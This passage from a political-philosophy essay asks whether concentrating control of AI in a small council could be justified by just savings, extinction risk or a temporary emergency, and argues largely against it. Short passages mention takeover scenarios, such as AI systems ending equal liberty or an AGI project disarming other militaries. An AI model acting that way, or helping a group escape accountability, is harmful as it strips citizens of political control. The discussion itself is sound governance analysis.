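3. Work out the average in each outcome, then allow for the odds. The averages are 7 and 1, so the answer is 4, and saving is worse.

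Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the calculations that give 7 and 5. When people make several decisions in a row, either method can lead them to a plan that, however events turn out, leaves everybody worse off than another available plan with the same people. The remaining method avoids this problem and amounts to choosing the policy with the highest expected average well-being.

This could demand far more than Picchio does. If a hundred generations of equal size are certain to exist, each contributes 1% to the average, so even a severe loss to the first generation can raise the average if it gives the other ninety-nine a modest gain. But the average doesn't rise merely because there are more people, so a future with a trillion happy people scores no better than one with a billion who are equally happy. This removes one attraction of the argument from numbers.

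### Priority to the worse off, and the case against saving more

Steven Wall reaches a conclusion close to Picchio's by a different argument. According to Picchio, Wall bases both the difference principle and saving on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians give the poor extra but not absolute weight, so a large enough gain for richer people can justify some loss to poorer ones.

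In Picchio's table, when society moves from no saving to Rawls's schedule, the first generation loses 1 unit and the next three columns show gains of 1, 3 and 3. If a unit counts five times as much for the first generation as for the others, the loss counts as 5 and the gains as 7, so saving is worthwhile. The total gain grows as more generations are added, so a prioritarian might end up demanding a good deal from the poor. Picchio objects that Wall misreads the difference principle, which is based on reciprocity. On that reading, better-off people may gain only on terms that also benefit the worse off, and a large gain to the rich doesn't by itself meet that condition.

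Other Rawlsians resist more saving. In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries classifies theories by whether they forbid, permit or require a generation to leave more than it inherited. Once just institutions are secure, Picchio and Wall require further saving. Attas permits it, provided that it benefits the least advantaged. In *Are generational savings unjust?*, Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) hold that further saving is unjust, with some exceptions.

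Generosity to one's grandchildren can be unjust, because a society could give any surplus it leaves them to its own poorest members instead. If the next generation's poor will already be at least as well off as today's poor, saving more withholds money from today's poor to benefit people who are no worse off. In the council's case, a low-paid American could therefore object to the extra datacentres even if she had kept an equal vote.

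### Would any of these views put saving above liberty?

A higher rate of saving would not justify taking away citizens' equal say, as the council wants to do. The council has to find a duty to later people that ranks at least as high as the basic liberties.

Picchio's positive savings principle takes the same place in the ranking as Rawls's, and he rejects extreme saving partly because it would need a higher rank. His principle doesn't favour the council even on wealth, because it requires growth but not the fastest possible growth. Equal control already met that requirement in the earlier comparison, where the poorest group grew richer in each generation. If Friedman is right that growth matters partly because it supports democratic institutions, it would be strange to give up those institutions for more growth.

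Wall and Attas also leave the priority of liberty unchanged, since their dispute with Rawls concerns income and wealth. A prioritarian could weigh political influence against income, giving extra weight to whoever has least of either, but that would mean rejecting Rawls's first principle, a much larger step than revising his view of saving.

Gaspart and Gosseries do change the ranking. They base the duty to save in the accumulation stage on the priority of liberty, and apply the difference principle to the steady-state stage. This explains well why Rawls lets early generations make their own poor worse off by saving, since liberty outranks the difference principle and people need some capital to have secure liberties at all. It also ranks early saving much higher than Rawls does, which would support the case for a council in a country too poor to run courts. But saving has this rank only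 while it helps to secure the basic liberties. The council of Project Fortress would be removing one of those liberties, and once institutions were just, Gaspart and Gosseries would generally forbid the extra accumulation it promises.

The average view provides the best argument for the council. If the parties adopted it for every question, liberty would count only as far as it contributed to well-being, and a big enough gain in wealth could outweigh its loss. But Gustafsson and Mogensen derive the view to answer the problem of saving, and a contract theorist can accept it for saving without extending it to political rights. Picchio notes that Rawls came to connect maximin mainly with the first principle. People who might lose their freedom of conscience or their vote could hardly accept that loss, which gives them a reason for caution that they lack when they choose a savings rate.

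If someone does extend the average view to everything, the earlier calculation gives the same result as long as the same number of people exist under both policies, because dividing both sides by that number doesn't change the comparison. The council would still have to be at least 99.8% sure that its control would end.

Arrow points out, however, that if each person preferred more liberty to any amount of income, a utilitarian who added up satisfactions would also put liberty first, maximising total liberty before considering wealth. The council couldn't persuade her to trade liberty for wealth, but it could still persuade her to sacrifice the liberty of 8 billion people to protect that of a trillion. The average view therefore helps the council most when the council promises later people freedom rather than wealth.

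Hubin is the only writer here who directly doubts the ranking, although he wants less saving than Rawls. He suggests in a footnote that putting liberty first is probably wrong as a rule for all societies, and that useful principles may hold only for a certain period of development. Rawls made a similar concession, but their doubts give little support to a council that governs one of the richest countries in history.

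It is also hard to state the council's principle in a form that anyone behind the veil would choose. On Rawls's later approach, the parties must choose a rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Suppose the rule says that a generation should accept unequal political power whenever this would greatly benefit its successors. Nearly every generation has successors who might benefit, so a person who chose this rule would have to expect that she, her ancestors and her descendants all lived under councils, with political equality always put off for later generations.

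The council could propose a narrower rule that applies only to the generation that first builds AI capable of improving itself. Rawls excludes principles that refer to particular people by name or by a rigged description, and whether this rule does so is debatable. Either way, a person behind the veil would want to know why that generation should be the exception. The council's most plausible answer is that a mistake by that generation could prevent later ones from existing.

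## Whether the risk of human extinction changes the answer

Later generations can't benefit from wealth, votes or courts if they never exist. The leaders of Project Fortress could therefore drop their forecasts of growth and claim instead that sole control of AI makes it less likely that an AI system will kill everyone. Suppose they are right, and the risk of extinction is 2% if several companies develop AI under elected governments and 1.9% if the council controls it. These figures are invented, and researchers disagree about whether a single project would be safer at all. This is the hardest case for a Rawlsian, because Rawls wrote about what each generation should leave to the next and assumed there would be a next one.

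### Does the just savings principle cover extinction?

On one reading, the principle doesn't apply to extinction. A savings schedule fixes how much people set aside for their successors, so it assumes there will be successors. Picchio thinks people behind the veil of ignorance couldn't consider ending their society early to consume more. In his view, the case of a generation that knew it was the last, perhaps because of universal infertility, "calls for radical revision" of Rawls's theory, or perhaps for an entirely new theory.

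People who face a 2% risk of extinction will probably have successors, so they still have to decide how much to save, and the schedule works for them. Rawls lets people give less weight to a benefit that might never arrive. If saving 5 units would give the next generation 20, a 2% chance that there will be no next generation lowers the expected gain to 19.6. Oddly, the risk of extinction then becomes a reason to save slightly less, and the calculation gives no reason to reduce the risk.

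On another reading, the duty to preserve just institutions includes preserving a society that can have them. Institutions need people as well as capital, so a generation that recklessly risked human extinction would fail in this duty, as would one that let its courts decay. On this reading, if a faster AI programme would raise the incomes of poor Americans but add a percentage point to the risk of extinction, the government would have to reject it, because just savings ranks above the difference principle.

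This reading better fits the purpose of saving, but it needs a limit. A duty to keep society going might seem to imply a duty to have children, and a government that enforced such a duty would violate the integrity of the person, which is a basic liberty. A duty not to destroy a society is easier to accept, and the AI case requires only that duty.

Even on this reading, the duty of just savings ranks below the basic liberties. The council will call that absurd, since nobody can vote after an extinction. But if the catastrophe would happen soon, the citizens the council now governs would lose their own lives and liberties. Rawls already allows a society to restrict liberty for the sake of liberty, on terms that those with less of it could accept, so the council can argue on that basis without appealing to just savings.

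### A first generation that leaves no descendants

Perhaps people behind the veil would choose a principle that protects human survival. Mogensen describes a puzzle, which he credits to Gustafsson, that makes this doubtful. Suppose they can choose between two rules, with invented payoffs:

| Rule | Generation 1 | Generations 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing and leave no descendants | 10 | never exist |
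| Save for the next generation | 6 | 30 each |

The veil should stop them from knowing which generation they belong to, but the first rule seems to reveal it. If they belonged to the fifth generation, choosing that rule would mean that the first generation had left no descendants, so they wouldn't exist to choose it. They conclude that they are the first generation. They are better off with 10 units than with 6, so they save nothing and humanity ends with them.

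Mogensen doubts that the first rule can legitimately be removed from the list because it reveals the parties' position. The veil hides facts that would let people favour themselves over others, but if the parties choose this rule, there are no other people. Rawls's ban on principles that single out particular people doesn't justify removing the rule either, because it can be stated in general terms that apply to every generation.

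Mogensen's solution uses the evidential theory of choice that he also applies to saving. If a person thinks her choice causally determines whether later people exist, she can work out that she belongs to the first generation, since her own existence can't depend on what she is about to choose. If she treats her choice only as evidence about the world, she can't work this out in advance. Choosing the first rule would be evidence that she is in the only generation and has 10 units. Choosing to save would be evidence that there are ten generations, nine of them much richer, and that she may well belong to one of the nine, so she would probably prefer to save.

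This solves the puzzle, but it protects humanity only because later generations are richer. If they had 8 units each instead of 30, the same person would prefer to learn that nobody came after her. A very cautious person would prefer this even with the original figures, because her worst position is 10 units under the first rule and 6 under the second. Picchio could exclude the first rule on the ground that society is cooperation between generations, but the contract would then assume human survival, and the people behind the veil would have given no reason for it.

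### Whom would concentrated control benefit?

The council's claim that it benefits later generations runs into the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies affect who is born, so probably nobody alive after a century of the council's rule would have existed if control had stayed shared. As Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, if helping future people would change which people exist, and those who would exist without the help would have lives worth living, it is hard to see how any future person could have a claim to the help based on their well-being.

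Suppose a woman is born in 2130 under the council, with 400 units of wealth and hardly any political influence. She wouldn't have existed under shared control, so the council can't tell her that she would have had only 170 units, and she can't complain that she would have had an equal say. If the problem defeats the council's promise of wealth, it might also seem to defeat any complaint from people born under a permanent dictatorship.

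A Rawlsian can reply that the woman's complaint is that her institutions deny her what they owe every citizen, which doesn't require comparing her life with another she might have had. A child born into slavery has a complaint of this kind, even if her parents would never have met had they been free. The council could use the same reply to argue that later people have a claim to just institutions and to enough capital to support those institutions, but not that they have a claim to 400 units, because Rawls doesn't think earlier generations owe anyone great wealth.

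Extinction is a more extreme case than a policy that changes who is born. Under such a policy, somebody still lives with the results, but people who are never born have no institutions to complain about. Most extinctions would still have victims, because unless humanity ends when people simply stop having children, the catastrophe kills the last generation. If an AI system destroyed humanity in 2150, perhaps 10 billion people would have the ordinary complaint that it killed them. The council could speak for them without claiming to speak for a trillion others who never existed.

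### What contractualists find wrong with extinction

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also tests principles by asking what people could agree to, but without a veil of ignorance. An action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and nobody may combine several people's objections.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four possible objections to extinction. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the objections about suffering, death and trauma, because the others aren't any particular person's complaint.

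The psychological objection may be stronger than it sounds. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked people to imagine that they would live out their normal lives but that the earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He thought many would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, because much of what people do makes sense to them only if others will carry on after them. A living person could therefore object to the end of humanity in 2150 even though it would not shorten her life.

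Many people will still feel that Finneron-Burns has left something out. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two accounts of what that might be. On the first, we should keep humanity going because more happy lives are better. On the second, humanity has value in itself, and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but doesn't necessarily want as many speakers as possible. In the same way, the second account can explain why extinction would be terrible without making a future of a trillion people a thousand times more important than one of a billion. On that account, the council would still have a reason to prevent extinction, but it could no longer argue that the enormous number of future people outweighs everybody's political rights.

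Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* challenges Finneron-Burns and Frick's shared assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. If that assumption is wrong, the council could speak for the trillion possible future people. But it would then have to explain why a couple who decide against a third child haven't also wronged the child they could have had.

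Torres (2025) names the main positions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it happens, so an AI system that killed everyone would do wrong by killing them. On further-loss views, losing everything that would have come later makes extinction worse. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. The council's appeal to the unborn depends on a further-loss view, but people who hold an equivalence view would also want to stop an AI system from killing 8 billion people.

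### Small chances of saving everyone

Contractualists have trouble with small risks, even when the people at risk are already alive. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them, but the money could instead pay for a treatment almost certain to save Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average. A contractualist who compares people's prospects one at a time must treat Arthur, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others only a tiny risk.

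A contractualist could look at outcomes instead, and count the people who will die without the pill, whoever they turn out to be. If each person's risk is independent, about 5,000 of them will die, and they have complaints as serious as Arthur's. But Curran points out that many catastrophes would kill either everyone at risk or no one. The asteroid has a 0.005% chance of killing all 100 million people, so a contractualist has to discount each person's complaint by 99.995%. She argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermist projects generate only very weak claims from future people from both perspectives.

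The same reasoning seems to give the wrong answer in another of her examples, in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or save Donald, a patient who lives far away. Contractualism appears to favour saving Donald, although most people think a government should protect its cities.

Curran replies that governments should justify programmes of protection as a whole. If 6,000 cities each faced a separate 0.05% risk of a volcanic eruption, the chance of at least one eruption would be about 95%, so a government that protected them all could expect to save somebody. This reply doesn't work very well for human extinction, because there is only one humanity to protect. If the total risk is 2%, even a programme that removed all of it would have only a one-in-fifty chance of making a difference.

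She also distinguishes between two reasons why a measure might have a small chance of saving lives. Earthquake-resistant buildings work reliably, and their chance of saving anyone this year is small only because earthquakes are rare. Attempts to shape the distant future are unlikely to succeed because we don't know how to shape it. A tested method of shutting down a dangerous AI system would resemble the buildings. The council's belief that fewer people in charge means fewer mistakes is more like a guess about the distant future.

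Few governments would accept Curran's strict comparison between individuals, and she admits that some of its results are hard to believe. A safety argument doesn't have to depend on that comparison. Governments already add up small reductions in risk when they make ordinary public policy, and they can do so without counting anyone who hasn't been born.

### The case from people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that appeals to future generations justify more than governments can do in practice. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that did this would soon lose the support of most of its citizens. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes a better case for reducing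 the risk.

They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and a ten-year package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate:

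1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefits may not come until the end of the decade. Discounting them by 7% a year reduces their value to $646 billion.
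5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley chose these figures to be cautious. If they instead assume a reduction of 0.5 points, which they think is more realistic, and use the department's main value for a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. Nobody can measure the reduction, so their claim rests on judgement. If there were a thousand versions of our world, they think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

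Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives on average.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people | Each person's extra chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 point | 80 million | 1 in 100 |
| 10 points | 800 million | 1 in 10 |

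Cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million people alive today, on average. If a trillion people would live after us barring extinction, it would also allow a billion of them to exist, on average, which is 125 times as many. But saving the 8 million would already justify a great deal of money and inconvenience.

Saving people alive today can also be a reason for less caution. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a fifth of those deaths, a project that took an extra year to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would lose 12 million lives to save an expected 8 million. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures. Someone who also counts the trillion people not yet born would accept the delay, so leaving out future generations can change how fast a government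 should develop AI.

### What the council would have to show

Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't require anyone to give up political influence. It includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which Congress could approve in an ordinary budget. Their argument supports spending much more on safety, but the council needs a further argument to show that safety requires the council to be in control.

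The argument for a council would also have to count only the safety the council adds to what accountable governments could achieve. Shulman and Thornley explain why that addition may be smaller than it seems. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point. Similarly, a council that looked very useful in an unregulated industry might add little to good regulation.

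In Curran's examples, Arthur would get the treatment and other people would get the pill, whereas under the council the same citizen gains a little safety and loses her equal say. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she values political equality at 1,000 units and her life at 100,000. An extra 1-in-1,000 chance of survival is worth 100 units to her, so she should refuse. She would be indifferent if the council cut the risk by one percentage point, and a cut of 10 points would make the bargain easy to accept.

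Rawls wouldn't want citizens to trade their liberties at a fixed rate. But a very large and well-supported reduction in the risk could fall under his exception for restrictions that protect people's other liberties, since people lose all their liberties when they die. The council would owe the same justification to people in Nigeria or Peru, because it counts their lives among the 8 million and gives them no say either.

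Future generations could still affect the decision because people alive now care about them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later people. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges where survivors could restart civilisation. Citizens might offer more after thinking about it. In a survey the two cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life now.

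Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should go no further than their fellow citizens will accept. They warn that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" might use the government to place burdens on the living, and they want longtermists to commit in advance to respecting what citizens prefer. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, likewise find that longtermism conflicts less with democracy and legitimacy than it first appears to. Longtermists and other citizens agree on a good deal about extinction risk, since a measure that stops an AI system from killing everyone alive also protects everyone who might come later.

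A safety argument also supports only the powers that safety requires. The danger of extinction might justify letting a small group halt the training of an AI system without a vote, but not letting it decide how to redistribute income or where to build roads, as the council of Project Fortress does. If engineers found a reliable way to control the systems, citizens who had accepted less influence in order to stay alive would lose that reason for accepting it.

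## The argument for temporary concentration

The leaders of Project Fortress could offer to give up their power once the danger from AI had passed. They would admit that citizens were losing their equal say, but argue that a few years without it could secure equal liberty for everyone who came later. Rawls can't reject this offer the way he rejects offers of wealth in exchange for liberty, because he lets a society restrict liberty for the sake of liberty.

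### Rawls's exceptions to equal liberty

Rawls sets out the exceptions in four sections of *A Theory of Justice*. Section 46 contains his formal rule, that people left with less liberty than others must find the restriction acceptable. Sections 26, 39 and 82 add an exception for societies that can't yet establish the basic liberties. Such a society may deny some of them if that is necessary for people to enjoy them "in due course".

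Rawls tightened this exception when he revised the book for a German translation in 1975. The new wording appeared in English in 1999.

| Section | 1971 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Restrictions must be necessary "to prepare the way for a free society" | Restrictions must be necessary "to prepare the way for the time when they are no longer justified" |
| 39 | Giving up some political freedom may be "reasonable" if "the long-run benefits are great enough" to make a less fortunate society free | Giving it up may be "necessary" when "this is required" to make a less fortunate society free |
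| 82 | Denying equal liberty must be necessary "to enhance the quality of civilization" | Denying it must be necessary "to change the quality of civilization" |

The change to section 39 matters most for the council. Under the 1971 wording, the council could argue that the long-run benefits of its rule were large enough, which comes close to ordinary weighing of benefits against harms. Under the revised wording, it has to show that people couldn't reach equal liberty without its rule.

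Political rights are among the easiest liberties to restrict under this exception. Rawls thinks unequal political liberty might conceivably have been permissible in the eighteenth century, but that slavery, serfdom and religious intolerance certainly were not. So a council that took away people's political influence but left their religion and personal safety alone would be imposing the kind of sacrifice he is most willing to allow.

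He also defends a transitional form of slavery. In his example, city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. The prisoners are better off than they would have been, every citizen runs the same risk of capture, and children don't inherit the status. He expects that the cities will eventually exchange prisoners and give up slavery. The council's rule might be defensible on similar grounds if citizens would otherwise lose all their liberties. It would be harder to defend if the leaders ran no risk of sharing the citizens' position, or if they could pass their power on to successors.

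The council's first difficulty is that this exception covers societies that can't establish equal liberty, and Rawls thought the United States could. He added in his 1981 lecture that whether Americans had the political will was "a different question entirely". So the council can't rely on the exception just because Congress has been slow to regulate AI. It has to argue that the country now has the conditions for equal liberty but is about to lose them.

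The lecture also contains a test for that kind of claim. Rawls asks when a government may suppress political speech, which he regards as a partial suspension of democracy. He requires a constitutional crisis, in which democratic institutions can't work effectively and their own emergency procedures can't operate. A war or a threat to destroy the state is not enough. He points out that the United States held elections during the Civil War, and he doubts that the country has ever had such a crisis. The council proposes to suspend much more of democracy than free speech, so it should have to pass at least as strict a test.

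Rawls contrasts his test with the Supreme Court's in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. The Court asked whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. Rawls objects that this reads like a maxim of decision theory, since even a remote danger can justify repression if it is great enough. Human extinction is about as great an evil as anyone can imagine, so a council could pass the Court's test by removing a very small risk of it, but to pass Rawls's it would have to show that Congress and the courts couldn't deal with the danger.

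### A few years without equal liberty

The council could argue as follows:

1. Within a few years, AI may enable a dictator, or AI systems themselves, to end equal liberty permanently.
2. Elected governments that share control of AI can't prevent this in time, even with emergency powers.
3. A small group with sole control could make the most capable systems safe and then hand control back.
4. Citizens who lose their equal say for those few years would otherwise probably lose it for life.
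5. So a short period of concentrated control protects the liberty of the people who live under it, as well as the liberty of everyone born later.

This is the best argument for concentration that a Rawlsian could accept. It doesn't rely on trading votes for wealth, so the priority of liberty doesn't settle it. It also doesn't depend on the benefits to a trillion future people, although they would benefit too.

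Suppose that shared control carries a 20% chance that everyone will soon lose equal liberty for good, and that five years of rule by the council would reduce this to 10%. The table shows how many years of equal liberty three people could expect. The last column adds a 5-point risk that the council never steps down, which raises the total risk to 15%. All the figures are invented.

| Person | Shared control | Council certain to step down | Council that might stay |
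|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75, with 10 years to live | 8 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Aged 30, with 50 years to live | 40 | 40.5 | 38.25 |
| Born later, with 60 years as an adult | 48 | 54 | 51 |

The 30-year-old gains slightly if the council is certain to step down, but loses if it might stay. The person born later gains in both cases. The 75-year-old loses in both, because five years is half the life she has left. Rawls doesn't measure liberty in years, and he would consider a representative citizen instead of people of particular ages. But the example shows that present and later people can have opposing interests even when only liberty is at stake.

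It therefore matters whose gain counts, and Rawls leaves this a little unclear. When he says that "everyone" must be able to enjoy the liberties in due course, he could mean everyone alive by then, including people born after the restriction began. On that reading, the 30-year-old might have to accept a loss for the sake of the person born later. But he also says that the people with less liberty are always the ones a society must compensate, and that we should always judge the situation from their point of view. This second reading fits his formal rule better, and if it is what he means, the council has to show that citizens now alive would gain.

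The council might reply that citizens will be grateful afterwards. In a discussion of paternalism, Rawls imagines a psychological process that would convert two people with different religious beliefs to each other's view. He says nobody may put them through it against their will, even though both would come to accept their new beliefs sincerely. In the council's case, later gratitude would be especially poor evidence because the council would control the AI systems people used for news and advice.

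### Mill, Jonas and Mittiga

John Stuart Mill defended despotism as a preparation for freedom. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called it a legitimate way to govern people he considered barbarians, provided that it was meant to improve them and did. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he also allowed a free nation to accept a temporary dictator in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used all his power to remove whatever was keeping the nation from freedom. The council would have to make a very similar promise.

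Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, applied his argument about despotism to India. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, in *Provincializing Europe* (2000), objects that such thinking put colonised peoples in a waiting room of history. They were always told that they were not yet ready for self-government, and their rulers decided when they would be. The council would have the same advantage if it could decide for itself when AI had become safe.

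Mill denied that a good despot would be the best permanent ruler. He thought even a perfect one would leave people passive, because they would have no practice in managing their common affairs. On this view, a long period of despotism could make people less ready for freedom than they were at the start, and fifty years would do more of this damage than five.

The philosopher Hans Jonas was more concerned with survival than with preparing people for self-government. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had given the living the power to end genuine human life, and therefore a duty to ensure that it continued. He doubted that governments answerable to present voters would impose the necessary sacrifices, and thought that a well-informed and well-intentioned tyranny might be better at it. Critics such as the historian Richard Wolin have seen this as distrust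 of democracy. Jonas's argument also fits Rawls's exception badly, because a tyranny could keep humanity alive for centuries without ever restoring anyone's liberty. A particular tyrant may also lack the foresight that the argument requires.

Ross Mittiga makes a more limited argument in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). He distinguishes a government's most basic task, keeping people safe, from its duty to respect democracy and individual rights. A government can normally do both, but when an emergency makes that impossible, Mittiga thinks safety comes first, as it did when governments restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. If climate change became dangerous enough, he argues, a government might legitimately use authoritarian powers against it, for example by barring people with a record of climate denial from public office.

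Dan Shahar answered earlier arguments for authoritarian environmental policy in *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015). He argued that even someone very pessimistic about democracies should doubt that authoritarian governments would do better, since rulers who don't have to answer to citizens may use their freedom for other purposes. Mittiga's argument is conditional, so it can survive this objection, but only in cases where authoritarian power would work and nothing else would. Mittiga concludes that governments should act on climate change early enough that they never need authoritarian powers. A similar conclusion about AI would favour regulating it now over setting up a council later.

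### Five conditions for a valid case

Rawls's exceptions, together with the weaknesses of these earlier arguments, suggest five conditions that a case for temporary concentration has to meet.

1. No less unequal arrangement would do. This follows from the revised wording of section 39, and it rules out a council if Congress could handle the danger with ordinary or emergency powers.
2. The aim is equal liberty, not wealth. Rawls says that under reasonably favourable conditions we have no occasion to ask whether the economic gains of "technocratic but authoritarian institutions" could justify the loss of basic freedoms.
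3. The period is fixed. Rawls requires only that restrictions end eventually, so this condition goes beyond his text. The reason for adding it is Chakrabarty's, that rulers who choose the date can keep postponing it.
4. The burden is fairly shared. In the city-states, every citizen might be captured. A group that exempted itself from the restrictions, or imposed them on foreigners who got no protection in return, would not meet this condition.
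5. Return is credible. Rawls says we must "make sure" that a society is moving towards conditions in which the restrictions are no longer justified, and a ruler's promise is not enough for that.

A deadline isn't enough without the last two conditions. A council could promise to step down in 2035 and spend the years before then making sure nobody could remove it. It could also keep its promise after making foreigners bear most of the burden.

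### The interim coalition and Intelsat

The most detailed plan for temporary control is the coalition of democracies that Forethought described in January 2026. Forethought argues that the arrangement should be explicitly interim, because designing a good world government is very hard and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. A draft treaty would require the members to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, but the 2045 limit would apply even if the committee never agreed that it had.

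The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Besides the kill switches, Forethought suggests a second safeguard against an American takeover. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers needed to run an AI system, and divide them among the founders. Nobody could then decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

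The plan's main precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite system alone in the early 1960s, but chose a joint one, largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreements gave it 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block them for ever.

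In return for quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote share at 40%. They also took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start, although that transition lasted until 1979. So a dominant country did give up much of its control under an interim agreement, but the full process took about fifteen years.

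Intelsat is a weaker precedent for giving up power over other people, because a country couldn't use 60% of the votes in a satellite company to disarm its partners. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses, but argues that some differences make the model more suitable. In particular, the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power. That may be true while the project is being built. But in the scenario Forethought uses to argue for a coalition, a project with superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power. By then it might no longer need its allies' chips or engineers, and the allies would be relying mainly on safeguards they had set up earlier.

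### Three designs compared

| Condition | Time-bound coalition of democracies | Company answerable to its own board | Permanent benevolent controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No less unequal means | Possible, but needs evidence | Fails if a coalition could do the job | Fails if a temporary controller could do the job |
| Aim is equal liberty | Partly | Not by default | Fails, because political equality never returns |
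| Fixed period | Meets it | Not by default | Fails by definition |
| Burden fairly shared | Partly within the coalition, hardly at all outside it | Fails, because a few shareholders hold the power | Fails, because everyone else bears it permanently |
| Credible return | Partly | Weak | None offered |

Rawls's exception covers only restrictions that lead to their own removal. It doesn't cover those of a permanent controller, who never plans to remove them, even though that controller might protect religion, free speech and personal safety better than many democracies do. Someone could still defend permanent control as the only alternative to extinction, but not as a temporary sacrifice.

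A company could promise to hand over its systems after five years, but it is unclear who would enforce that promise. Forethought points out that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or stop obeying it. Even an obedient executive would answer to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. A government could impose a deadline, and while it remained strong enough to enforce it, the company would be easier to remove from control than a government project. But citizens would then be relying on the government's power over the company, and the board would add very little protection.

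The coalition does best, since citizens of its member countries could still vote out the governments that ran it. But its draft treaty promises longer and happier lives as well as safe and secure AGI that helps to protect individual rights, and members would also earn returns on their investment. A Rawlsian could accept the returns and the longer, happier lives as side effects, but not as reasons for unequal control. The treaty also promises new arrangements by a certain date, but not quite that they will be more equal.

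People outside the coalition have the strongest complaint. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a combined 10% of the equity. The commitment is the kind of benefit Rawls looks for, because it protects their other liberties. The equity would give them very little say. The plan would divide half of it equally among the countries and half by population, so if nearly every country outside the founding group qualified, Nigeria would hold about 0.2%. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. A Nigerian could reasonably refuse these terms unless she had good evidence that she would otherwise lose far more.

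Missing the deadline also needs to have consequences. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block new arrangements if they required a two-thirds majority, and it might prefer the interim ones. The coalition would come closer to meeting the conditions if its monopoly ended automatically when members missed the deadline. That might be dangerous if the systems were still unsafe in 2035. Members could instead allow one short extension if every founding country's legislature voted for it and the American share of the votes fell in the meantime.

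## Whether concentrated control would be handed back

Citizens who gave up their equal say would get it back only if the council of Project Fortress stepped down on time or somebody could remove it afterwards. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies and usually called them temporary, so there is plenty of evidence about whether rulers step down. Nobody has yet had to remove a group with sole control of the most capable AI, so the reasons to expect this to be hard come from how other rulers lost power.

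### The record of emergency powers

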